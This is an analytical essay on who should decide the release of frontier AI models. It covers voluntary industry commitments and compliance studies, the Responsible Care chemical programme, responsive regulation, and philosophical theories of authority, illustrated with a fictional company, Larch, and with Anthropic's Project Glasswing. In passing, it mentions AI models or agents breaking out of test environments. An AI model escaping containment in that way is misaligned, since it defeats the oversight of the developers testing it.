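Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a different set of promises, on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

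The alerts are the useful part of the Paris Call because if one developer's model breaks out of a test environment, the others can check their own systems for the same weakness. None of the American accord's four commitments is equivalent. The Paris Call is looser on testing, since a signatory can decide that testing a particular model would not be appropriate, while the accord calls for an outside assessment without qualification.

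The lists of signatories only partly overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Microsoft signed only in Paris, while Google and Meta signed only in Washington. Companies can therefore choose which promises to make, as well as whether to make any. Governments have been selective too. The governments of the United States and China did not join the Paris Call. New Vision reports that in September more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. France, which later hosted the Paris Call, did not join them.

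### Scoring the companies

The accord and the Paris Call are too recent for anyone to have measured compliance. Researchers have scored companies on older promises, chiefly the eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Seven companies made them that July, eight more followed in September, and Apple joined a year later. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased weights.

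*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero here may still have guarded its weights, because the researchers could see only public evidence and a company with excellent security has some reason to keep quiet about it. The method can also give a company credit for a practice that it describes better than it performs. The scores do establish that, for about half of what the companies promised, the public had no good evidence that anyone had kept the promise. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose how they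 meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

The 2023 commitments required companies to red-team their own models, or attack them in search of dangers, but GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* observed that they did not explicitly say how the results should affect a launch. A company could find something alarming, release the model anyway and still comply fully.

The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024) commits each company to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more later. METR counted twelve companies with a framework, all of them Seoul signatories, which puts compliance at 60%, even though the promise only required publishing a document.

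Publication is weak evidence of a framework's quality. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. A low score is not a breach of the Seoul commitments, because the criteria are stricter, but two of the most common gaps bear directly on release. Companies rarely stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, and rarely specified what capability would make them pause development.

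Breaches are hard to establish because the promises are vague. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without the safety document it usually published at launch, and released one about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had described the launch as experimental and considered the document not yet due. Both sides had a case, because nobody had defined when a model counts as released.

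The Seoul text also allows a company to change its approach if it explains the change publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt and gave its reasons. A company can therefore drop the most demanding part of its safety framework without violating the commitment that led it to write the framework. Compliance scores don't capture this kind of weakening because they measure conduct against the promises currently in force.

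### The chemical industry's experience

To tell whether a promise changed companies' behaviour, researchers need years of data, not scores from a single moment, on both companies that made the promise and companies that didn't. Such data exist for the chemical industry.

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes for areas such as pollution and plant safety. It made the program a condition of membership in 1989. Members reported their own progress. The association had no outside inspectors and, in the early years, did not expel members that failed to meet the codes.

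King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with federal records of the toxic chemicals that factories released between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Once the programme had begun, members did not improve faster than non-members, and there were signs that members improved more slowly.

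*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed the industry until 2001 and adjusted for the fact that the companies that join are not a random sample. It estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

One plausible explanation is that membership improved a company's reputation whether or not it cleaned up. That would attract the companies with the worst reputations, and without sanctions they would face no pressure to follow through.

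But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. The difference between the results for emissions and accidents makes sense given who bears the harm. Toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours, but an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks.

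AI can harm both the company that develops it and outsiders. A company that learns how to keep its agents from breaking out of a test environment spares itself lawsuits and embarrassment, so voluntary standards on containment may work rather well. But most of the harm from releasing a model too early falls on strangers, such as hospitals whose software the model helps someone attack, so pollution is the closer comparison for release rules. The AI accord improves on the early Responsible Care programme by providing for an outside auditor, which the chemical programme introduced only in the 2000s.

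### Promises under threat of law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can answer that the chemical association's mistake was having no sanction to fall back on, such as the threat of a stricter law.

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, gave this idea its standard form. It describes a regulator's powers as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, which is cheap and usually enough. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then to civil penalties, and eventually to revoking the company's licence at the peak. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Persuasion works because the regulator has severe sanctions available, so it seldom needs to use them. The book applies the same reasoning to whole industries. The state lets an industry regulate itself, and imposes stricter regulation if the industry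 fails.

The more a breach would raise the odds of a law, the stricter the promise that the threat of the law can sustain. Suppose that Larch would give up $100 million by waiting 90 days, and that a strict statute would cost it $300 million. If Larch expects a breach to raise the chance of the statute from 10% to 60%, the expected cost of the breach is 0.5 × 300 = $150 million, and it waits. If Congress is so divided that a breach would raise the chance only to 20%, the expected cost is $30 million, which is too little to keep Larch waiting. In a large industry, each company also has reason to think that its own conduct will hardly affect the legislature, while it would keep all the profit from an early launch. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) formally models bargaining over pollution along these lines and finds that a weaker threat of legislation tends to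 produce weaker voluntary agreements.

The best evidence on real companies comes from *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), which studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had committed to self-policing were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions, and plants with a poor record were the least likely of all. If this carries over to AI, frequent inspection would do more than threats from Congress to make companies keep their commitments. No federal inspector currently has the right to enter an AI company and examine an unreleased model.

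Setting the pyramid beside American arrangements for releasing frontier models shows how little stands above the base.

| Level of the pyramid | Equivalent for the release of a frontier model, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | CAISI testing, the June framework, the September accord |
| Warning | No federal agency has a general release rule of which it could warn a company |
| Civil penalty | None under a federal AI statute; California can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
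| Criminal penalty | Federal law punishes hacking, but early release is not in itself an offence |
| Suspending or revoking a licence | No licence exists, though the export controls of June 2026 had a similar effect for a time |

The June controls proved that the government can stop a release. But they do not complete the pyramid, because a sanction encourages cooperation only if companies know what conduct will trigger it. Anthropic had broken no published rule. A developer watching that episode would have learned to stay on good terms with officials rather than to keep its promises.

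On new legislation, the administration presents the absence of compulsion as an achievement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which summarizes the June order, contrasts working "hand-in-hand" with industry to the previous government's "top-down" approach. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in the House's earlier report on AI legislation. Political donations may further weaken the threat of legislation. The Straits Times notes that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president, and that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave it $25 million.

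Public opinion pushes the other way. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, also cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The accord itself acknowledges that its steps might one day become law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes the Democrats' November victory as a "blue tidal wave" and predicts more congressional oversight and enforcement activity in the coming year. But a hostile Congress can summon executives and demand documents far more easily than it can legislate, since the president can veto a bill he opposes and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers. For the rest of Trump's term, a company that breaks a promise is therefore more likely to face critical questions at a hearing than a new law.

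WilmerHale advises its clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those they make match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. More scrutiny gives companies a stronger reason to keep their promises but, as this advice suggests, it also gives them a reason to promise less, or to word their promises too vaguely for anyone to use against them.

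Opinions on the accord divide roughly by what people expect to follow it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, calls it "in many ways a positive step" on a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but holds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord is intended to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. This view has some merit, because nobody yet knows which controls work best on frontier models, and companies can revise a promise faster than Congress can amend a statute.

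Even before the accord existed, Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had rejected self-regulation as sufficient. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he wants to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. Flexible commitments don't ensure this, because a company can revise them in its own interest. Londoño's path would address Wheeler's concern only if it led to a standard that a company could not abandon when it became expensive to follow.

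State law is currently the closest thing to such a standard, and the administration wants less of it. The White House's summary of the June order lists among the president's achievements a December 2025 order to protect AI companies from what the summary calls an inconsistent and costly compliance regime of varying state laws. Congress has also tried to override those laws, so far without success. If it succeeded without passing a federal standard, the pyramid would lose California's penalties, and no AI statute would back the companies' promises.

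## What gives a rule-maker the right to be obeyed

Suppose that Larch, the invented company from earlier, has finished a model that finds flaws in hospital software faster than hospitals can repair them. A delay of 90 days would give the hospitals time to catch up, and everyone who has studied the matter agrees that the delay is worth its cost. The release could be blocked in any of these ways:

- Larch's own managers decide to keep the model inside the company for 90 days.
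- A government agency, acting under a statute that an elected legislature passed, orders Larch to wait 90 days.
- An industry association that Larch never joined tells its members, who own nearly all the large data centres, not to run the model for 90 days.

The model, the delay and the reasons are the same in each case, and each body succeeds in blocking the release. If the managers, the agency and the association differ in their right to impose the delay, something other than the wisdom of the decision must explain why. Political philosophers have proposed several explanations and disagree about which of these bodies has the right.

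### Consent

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, separates two judgements that people often confuse. To justify a state is to show that it is morally acceptable and preferable to having no state. A legitimate state has the exclusive right to impose binding duties on particular people, along with the right to have them comply and to use force if they don't. Simmons compares the state to a business. Even if an insurer is efficient, charitable and cheap, you owe it nothing until you buy a policy. On this view, which Simmons takes from Locke, a state gains rights over a person only through its dealings with that person, and free, informed consent is the clearest example.

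The association therefore has no authority over Larch. Its reasons are sound, but that doesn't give it authority, just as setting sound prices doesn't give the insurer authority. The association would have authority if Larch had joined and agreed to follow its rulings.

Larch's managers, by contrast, give no orders to outsiders. A hospital that wanted the model has to go without it, but Larch has placed no new duty on it. The managers have what philosophers call a liberty, a permission to act that doesn't oblige anyone else to obey. They do have authority over Larch's engineers, who accepted it when they took the job.

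Under consent theory, the agency's authority depends on whether the people behind Larch consented to the state. The best-known objection to the theory is that hardly anyone has. Simmons explains in *Political Obligation and Authority* that few citizens take an oath of allegiance except under some threat, and that voting doesn't amount to consent, because the law binds nonvoters equally. Staying in the country isn't good evidence of consent either when leaving is expensive and every other country makes similar demands. David Hume compared the resident to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

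Simmons accepts the conclusion that existing states lack authority over most of their citizens, a position called philosophical anarchism. A philosophical anarchist of this kind decides case by case whether to follow a law, but still has a duty not to harm others. Larch should therefore wait because a release would endanger patients, not because the agency told it to. Simmons also allows a state to demand whatever one private person may demand of another, so an official could presumably stop Larch from endangering people, much as a bystander may grab a reckless stranger's arm. But the agency would lose the right to settle doubtful cases, where Larch sincerely believes its model is safe and where people most want a regulator.

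Simmons goes further and holds that if a scheme would collapse without people who don't want to join, this shows that it has no right to force them in. Release rules are fragile in this way, because one developer that refuses to wait can make it pointless for the others to wait.

But his premises fit individuals better than they fit AI companies. He begins from the natural freedom of persons, whereas a corporation exists because its founders applied to a government for a charter and received limited liability in return. That looks more like express consent than anything an ordinary resident does, although it is debatable whether the founders agreed to every later statute by applying.

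Kant argued instead that people must accept a common law because anyone who lives beside others without one makes their rights insecure. Simmons replies that a person who stays outside a secure society while respecting its members' rights is a minor threat and easy to counter. That is plausible for a hermit but much less so for a company whose product can break into hospital networks, so Kant's argument is stronger against Larch than against the lone dissenter Simmons has in mind.

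### An equal say

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, starts from disagreement instead of natural freedom. People differ sincerely about justice and the common good, yet they have to live under the same laws. Christiano holds that a society must treat its members as equals in a way each of them can see, a principle he calls public equality. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that democracy satisfies this principle because, when everyone has an equal say in making a law, even those who think the law is a mistake can see that the others counted their judgement equally. Those who then ignore the law because they trust their own judgement more rank themselves above their fellow citizens.

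On this account the agency has a right to be obeyed that the managers and the association lack. Larch's chief executive had one vote for the legislature, and so did each nurse in the hospitals. The agency's officials were not directly elected, so the argument covers them only as far as the legislature controls what they do.

The agency would keep its authority even if it were wrong, for example if 30 days would have been enough. Christiano thinks democratic laws can bind people even when they are seriously unjust, but lose their authority when they openly treat some people as inferiors. A law that stripped a single innocent citizen of the vote for one election would lose its authority, and so would one that violated core liberal rights such as freedom of expression. Authority also fails where a sizeable group never or almost never gets its way in votes. Larch would not be such a group merely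 because it had lost one vote about hospital software.

Critics such as Richard Arneson object that people should judge a voting system, like any tool, by its results. If a panel of experts would protect patients better than an elected legislature, these critics see no reason to prefer the legislature. C. L. Ten raised a related worry about Christiano's theory. If bad enough laws can cancel democracy's authority, then that authority seems to depend on results after all. Christiano answers that a thing can be valuable in itself but only under certain conditions. Many people, for example, value pleasure for its own sake, except when a sadist enjoys someone's pain.

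He also cites growing evidence that robust democracies protect basic rights better than authoritarian states do. Because that evidence compares whole political systems, it is a good reason not to let engineers govern a country, but it has little bearing on whether engineers or legislators would write better rules for releasing a model.

### Acting on reasons you already have

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that a body has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following its directives than by following your own judgement. In the matter at hand, acting on the right reasons must also be more important than deciding for yourself, which rules out, say, the choice of a spouse. When a body meets both conditions,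 its directive replaces your own weighing of the reasons, as when a patient who trusts a doctor takes the prescribed dose rather than averaging it with a guess.

Larch already has a reason not to endanger patients, so either the agency or the association might have authority over it. (Larch's managers could have authority over their engineers on the same basis.) We can't tell from the thought experiment whether either body does, because Raz's test depends on how reliably the body would be right compared with Larch deciding alone, and the thought experiment shows only that everyone was right in one case.

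Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous and should be delayed. Left to itself, Larch would delay 8 of those 20 and 2 of the 80 safe ones. The agency would delay 16 of the 20 and 10 of the safe ones. Each makes 14 mistakes. If failing to delay a dangerous model is five times as bad as delaying a safe one, Larch's mistakes add up to 62 and the agency's to 30, so Larch does better by obeying the agency. But suppose delaying a safe model is twice as bad as failing to delay a dangerous one, perhaps because the delay keeps a valuable tool from hospitals. The totals are then 16 for Larch and 24 for the agency, so Larch does better by following its own judgment.

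Someone has to decide how to weigh delay against safety. Technical skill can improve the estimates of how often each body errs, but it can't determine how much delay is worth accepting to protect a hospital. Christiano would say that people should settle this kind of disagreement as equals.

Under Raz's test, a government can also have authority over some people and not others. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he accepted that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Larch's best engineers might likewise owe the agency no obedience on whether their model is dangerous, but they could still owe it obedience on when to release the model. If Larch is willing to wait as long as its rivals do too, it needs a common rule, which expertise about its own model can't provide. The association could provide that rule as well as the agency could,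 if the rivals followed it.

The usual reply to Raz is that knowing better does not give anyone the right to command. David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy", as Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. A neighbour who understands your finances better than you do may give advice you would be foolish to ignore, but cannot order you to sell your house. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test also fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. The objection from expertise is most damaging to the association's case. Its staff may well be the best judges of dangerous models anywhere, but that alone doesn't entitle them to shut a company out of the data centres.

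Raz's theory still sets a useful requirement for any body that claims authority based on expertise. Rost points out that Raz limits the theory to cases where people can independently evaluate the authority's performance. If the association published none of its past test results, Larch could not know whether obeying it was wise.

### Power that others control

So far only Larch has had a complaint, but the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory gives the patients one too. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defined freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases every day of his life is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will.

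When Larch's managers hold the model back, the patients are safer, but their safety depends on the managers' choice. The managers could have released it, and no patient could have stopped them. A consent theorist who looks only at what Larch does with its own property would miss this dependence.

The association also dominates Larch, because it could close the data centres to any company, for good or spiteful reasons, and Larch has nobody to appeal to. Pettit holds that a state can interfere without dominating people if they share control over it equally and can contest its decisions. The agency meets this standard if a statute limits its powers, voters can change the statute and a court can overturn its orders. An agency that could block any model it liked would dominate Larch even if all its decisions were wise.

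Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that this ideal can't be achieved. Any group strong enough to restrain the powerful could also combine to oppress someone, so the capacity for arbitrary interference always remains. For example, a state with the power to stop Larch could also ruin it. But in *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit proposes that people have enough protection, even if they aren't completely safe, when they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. This makes non-domination a matter of degree, so the question of how well a company or patient can resist a rule-maker will seldom have a plain yes or no answer.

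### Who decides, how they decide and what results

Researchers who study regulation often use a simpler division. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people helping to choose policies or the officials who make them, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving people's problems. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between the two is open, accountable and efficient, and whether it includes those with an interest in the outcome.

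In the thought experiment, the results are the same whichever body decides, and the agency has the best claim to decide. The thought experiment doesn't specify how each body reached its decision. Suppose the agency's director settled on the delay over a private dinner with the head of Larch's main rival, and the staff wrote up the sound reasons afterwards. The hospitals would get the same 90 days, but Larch would have a serious grievance about how the decision was made.

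Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and that strong participation can partly make up for disappointing results. In her view, a good process can't make up for a lack of either, but a corrupt or secretive process damages the legitimacy that both provide. If she is right, the association needs more than fair meetings to earn the right to be obeyed by Larch, and the agency can undermine its own right if its meetings are corrupt.

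The philosopher Seth Lazar applies a similar division to the power people exercise through computer systems. He asks what they use it for, who holds it and how they exercise it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether the powerful are acting legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole community, not only to the person whose case they decided. A confidential letter from the agency to Larch would not be enough, because hospitals, rival developers and voters also have to judge whether the agency is using its power properly.

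Lazar is mainly concerned with decisions that organisations make using opaque computer systems. A release order is a decision about such a system, and officials might make it without using a computer. His argument still applies, because people can't hold anyone to account for a decision if they can't find out the reasons for it.

### Different audiences

The thought experiment has one rule-maker at a time, but in practice several public and private bodies may make rules about the same model, with none in overall charge. Julia Black's *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008) examines such arrangements. It focuses on perceived legitimacy, the belief of particular groups that a body has the right to govern. A body without police or courts behind it needs this belief more than a state does, because people who don't accept its rules can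 often ignore them.

Black finds that different groups accept a rule-making body on different grounds. Some ask whether it has a lawful mandate and follows proper procedure. Others ask whether it is effective, promotes values they share, or gives people a voice. What satisfies one group may alienate another. If the association gave patients' groups half the seats on its testing committee, patients might trust it more, but engineers might complain of being outvoted by people who can't read a test report. If it published its tests in full, journalists would approve, but hospitals might fear that the details would help hackers.

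Simmons would insist that none of this bears on whether the association has a right to govern. If belief were enough, he argues, a regime could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects. His criticism is fair as a point about rights, but Black's account still holds as an explanation of behaviour. It helps to predict which companies would follow the association's ruling, and to explain why an agency with an excellent legal mandate might still meet resistance from engineers who think it incompetent.

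### Who the governed are

All of these accounts refer to the consent, votes, reasons or freedom of the people a body governs. For a release rule, it is hard to tell who those people are. The order to wait 90 days applies only to Larch, but Larch's customers have to do without the model in the meantime. If Larch releases it early, a thief may use it against patients who have never heard of the company, many of them in other countries.

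One answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses similar reasoning. It argues that everyone should have a part in governing AI because everyone will feel its impact. Ordinary people would hold some of the decision-making power, through arrangements such as citizens' assemblies.

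Being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a say in it, though the principle is appealing when one thinks of the patients. Robert Nozick gave a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose to the same woman, and her choice will affect all of them deeply, yet none of them should get a vote on it. Larch's managers could argue that customers who want the model are like the disappointed suitors. They could hardly say so of the patients, because exposing people to attack wrongs them in a way that refusing a proposal does not. The principle therefore needs an account of which effects count, and people disagree about that as well.

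Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) raises another difficulty, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. A clinic in Nairobi may lose its records if the agency allows the model, but it will be unaffected if the agency blocks it. So one would have to know the outcome before drawing up the list of voters. Goodin concludes that a consistent version of the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything.

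Some theorists would give people a say in proportion to their stakes. A patient on a ventilator that runs on faulty software would then have more say than someone waiting for a slightly better app. But Larch, whose whole business may depend on the launch, could claim a larger share than any single patient. Restricting the vote to those the rule binds would give the patients no vote at all, since the rule doesn't require them to do anything. Counting everyone under the legislature's laws would include local patients but not the clinic.

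Christiano thinks equal votes suit people who have roughly equal stakes in a shared system of laws, courts and public services. He thinks people abroad should have some say too, but for now mainly through negotiation between governments. Such negotiation works only if the governments represent their people and don't exploit one another's weakness. A clinic in a country with little bargaining power would gain little from it.

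Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that outsiders should be able to challenge decisions after they are made, as well as be consulted beforehand. They observe that the public for a general-purpose model keeps changing as people find new uses for it, so no panel chosen in advance can represent everyone it will affect. When a company runs the consultation, it also chooses the questions and decides which recommendations are feasible. Cohen and Suzor argue that challenging decisions requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers and independent sources of information. In Larch's case, hospitals could bring a joint complaint, someone other than the original decision-maker would hear it, and the hospitals could rely on test results that Larch did not produce.

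This proposal eases Goodin's problem, since people can come forward once they find out that a decision affects them. It works well against a mistaken block, which a court can lift after three weeks, but less well against a release, because a challenge comes too late once Larch has published the weights. The hearing would have to take place before publication, when the clinic in Nairobi may not know that the release could harm it.

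### Five tests

The theories conflict too much for any one of them to serve as a neutral standard, but together they suggest what to look for in an actual rule-maker.

1. **Authorisation.** Did the company, or the public through its laws, give the body this power, and is the body staying within it? Simmons would accept only the consent of those bound, while Christiano would accept the law.
2. **Public reasons.** Has the body published its rule, and enough of its reasoning for outsiders to judge a decision? It may still hold back details that would help an attacker.
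3. **Competence.** Does its record show that it makes better release decisions than the company would make alone? The answer should state how it weighs missed dangers against needless delays.
4. **A means of challenge.** Can the company, and the people whom a release would endanger, take the decision to someone who didn't make it and has the power to change it?
5. **Removability.** Can the people it governs replace the decision-makers or take the power away, without needing the decision-makers' agreement?

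Rost proposes six similar conditions for judging whether a superintelligent AI could ever govern people, and a proposal that fails any one of them fails overall. Two of the conditions go beyond the tests above. Power must stay at the lowest level that can use it effectively, and the institution must hold up under stress. Rost admits that existing institutions such as central banks and courts don't meet all six conditions perfectly. For ordinary rule-makers, it makes more sense to ask how well they do on each test.

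Philosophers weigh these tests differently. Raz would base authority mainly on competence, whereas most of his critics think a competent body without authorisation can offer only good advice. Simmons would add that authorisation requires personal consent, so a body that passed every other test would still have no right over someone who had never consented.

Larch's managers have the authority to hold back their own product, and they may be highly competent, but the patients cannot appeal their decisions or remove them. The legislature has authorised the agency, and how well the agency meets the other tests depends on the statute and on how its officials behave. The association could improve its position considerably by publishing its results and setting up an independent appeals panel, but it would need Larch's signature or a law to gain authorisation.

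## Companies deciding the release of their own models

Hardly anyone disputes that Larch's managers may keep their own model inside the company. Real developers also decide when a model is safe enough to release, who gets it first and on what terms.

The case for letting companies decide when to release their own models has four premises. A developer owns its model because it paid to train it, and owners normally choose whether to sell what they make. The developer also knows the model best, because its staff work with it for months before most outsiders see it. It can act fastest, since it can switch off a hosted model in minutes, while a statute may take years to pass. Finally, it is accountable for its mistakes, because customers can leave and courts can award damages.

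Only ownership would by itself give a developer the right to decide whether to release its model. The developer's knowledge and speed are reasons to expect good decisions, and customers and courts can correct bad ones.

### Ball's case for private rules

Dean Ball gives the fullest defence of private rule-making in his 2025 essay for Hyperdimensional. He argues that nobody yet knows how to formally evaluate whether an AI system is safe or reliable, that people can describe the goals of AI governance only vaguely, and that a government should generally not use its powers to pursue a goal it cannot define. He adds that the first set of rules will probably be wrong or soon out of date, and that the best rules may differ between industries and even between two uses in the same organisation.

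Rule-makers therefore need to experiment, which governments do badly. Ball sees some virtue in this weakness, because people have good reason to want a state that can imprison or kill them to change its rules slowly and predictably. So he would leave the experimenting to private bodies for now. Later, the state could turn the practices that worked into law, or leave the private bodies in place and supervise them.

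Ball distinguishes private governance from governance by the industry, and he does not defend companies that decide alone. He wants other parts of society to take part, and asks for transparency rules and government oversight. Even with these measures, he calls trusting the AI field a risk, though one worth taking. His argument supports an independent standards body better than it supports a developer that writes, applies and revises its own rule.

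The argument is also weaker for release than for many other questions about AI. A private rule-maker cannot imprison anyone, but a company that experiments with an early release could still help someone shut down a hospital, and it cannot end the experiment if it has published the weights. Ball compares current AI policy to colonists on their way to Mars arguing about environmental permits before they have worked out how to get food and water. A reader of the essay replied that the comparison assumes nobody will die if the colonists neglect those rules. If an industrialist planned to pour toxic chemicals into the colony's water, the rules would quickly become a priority.

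A legislature can agree that nobody should get a model's help in building a biological weapon and still write a bad test for that goal. Ball's worry about premature rules therefore applies even to the gravest dangers, where the goal is easy enough to state.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, which is the clearest recent example of a company deciding alone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

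Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, taking the total well beyond the 120 to which the White House had objected in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) justifies the choice on the grounds that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

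That is a sensible way to choose, and the early results support it. Anthropic says the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. The Next Web quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier calling the launch "very much a PR play", although he also thought that the people panicking about the implications were right. The limit on access was breached on the day of the announcement, when a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission.

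An organisation that Anthropic hadn't chosen had few ways to get access. Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing programme, and security professionals could apply to a verification programme that Anthropic planned to open later. The announcement mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company. An unsuccessful applicant could complain publicly, wait, or use another model. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one.

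Being outside the programme hurt some organisations more than others. A hospital without access still benefited when a partner or Anthropic reported a flaw and the software's maintainers fixed it. A small security firm was at a disadvantage because two of its largest competitors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were launch partners. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had admitted about 200.

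OpenAI took a different approach a week after the Mythos announcement. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the expansion of a programme for security workers to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The company said it wanted to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

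A general criterion is fairer than a hand-picked list in one respect, since applicants can see what they must prove and point out when the company treats similar cases differently. But OpenAI still wrote the criteria and judged the applications. The contrast with Anthropic was also smaller than The Next Web's figure of thousands of defenders suggested. OpenAI announced that its security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was reserved for the highest tiers of the programme and would go first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

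The two approaches have since moved closer together. On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme through which security teams can apply for three tiers of access. Everyone else gets the publicly available Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work, but for now Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

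### Who decides inside the company

Safety frameworks determine who within a company can approve a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives the final decision to two people, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues criticise it. The two then decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead, and afterwards inform the board of directors and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

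The board and the Trust must both approve the risk report in one exceptional case, when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. An extra check makes sense here because any developer in a close race could make that argument about almost any release.

The company can rewrite the whole policy in a similar way. The two officers propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of the changes were minor. One strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Trust, since 29 April, demand an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval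 for its choice of reviewers.

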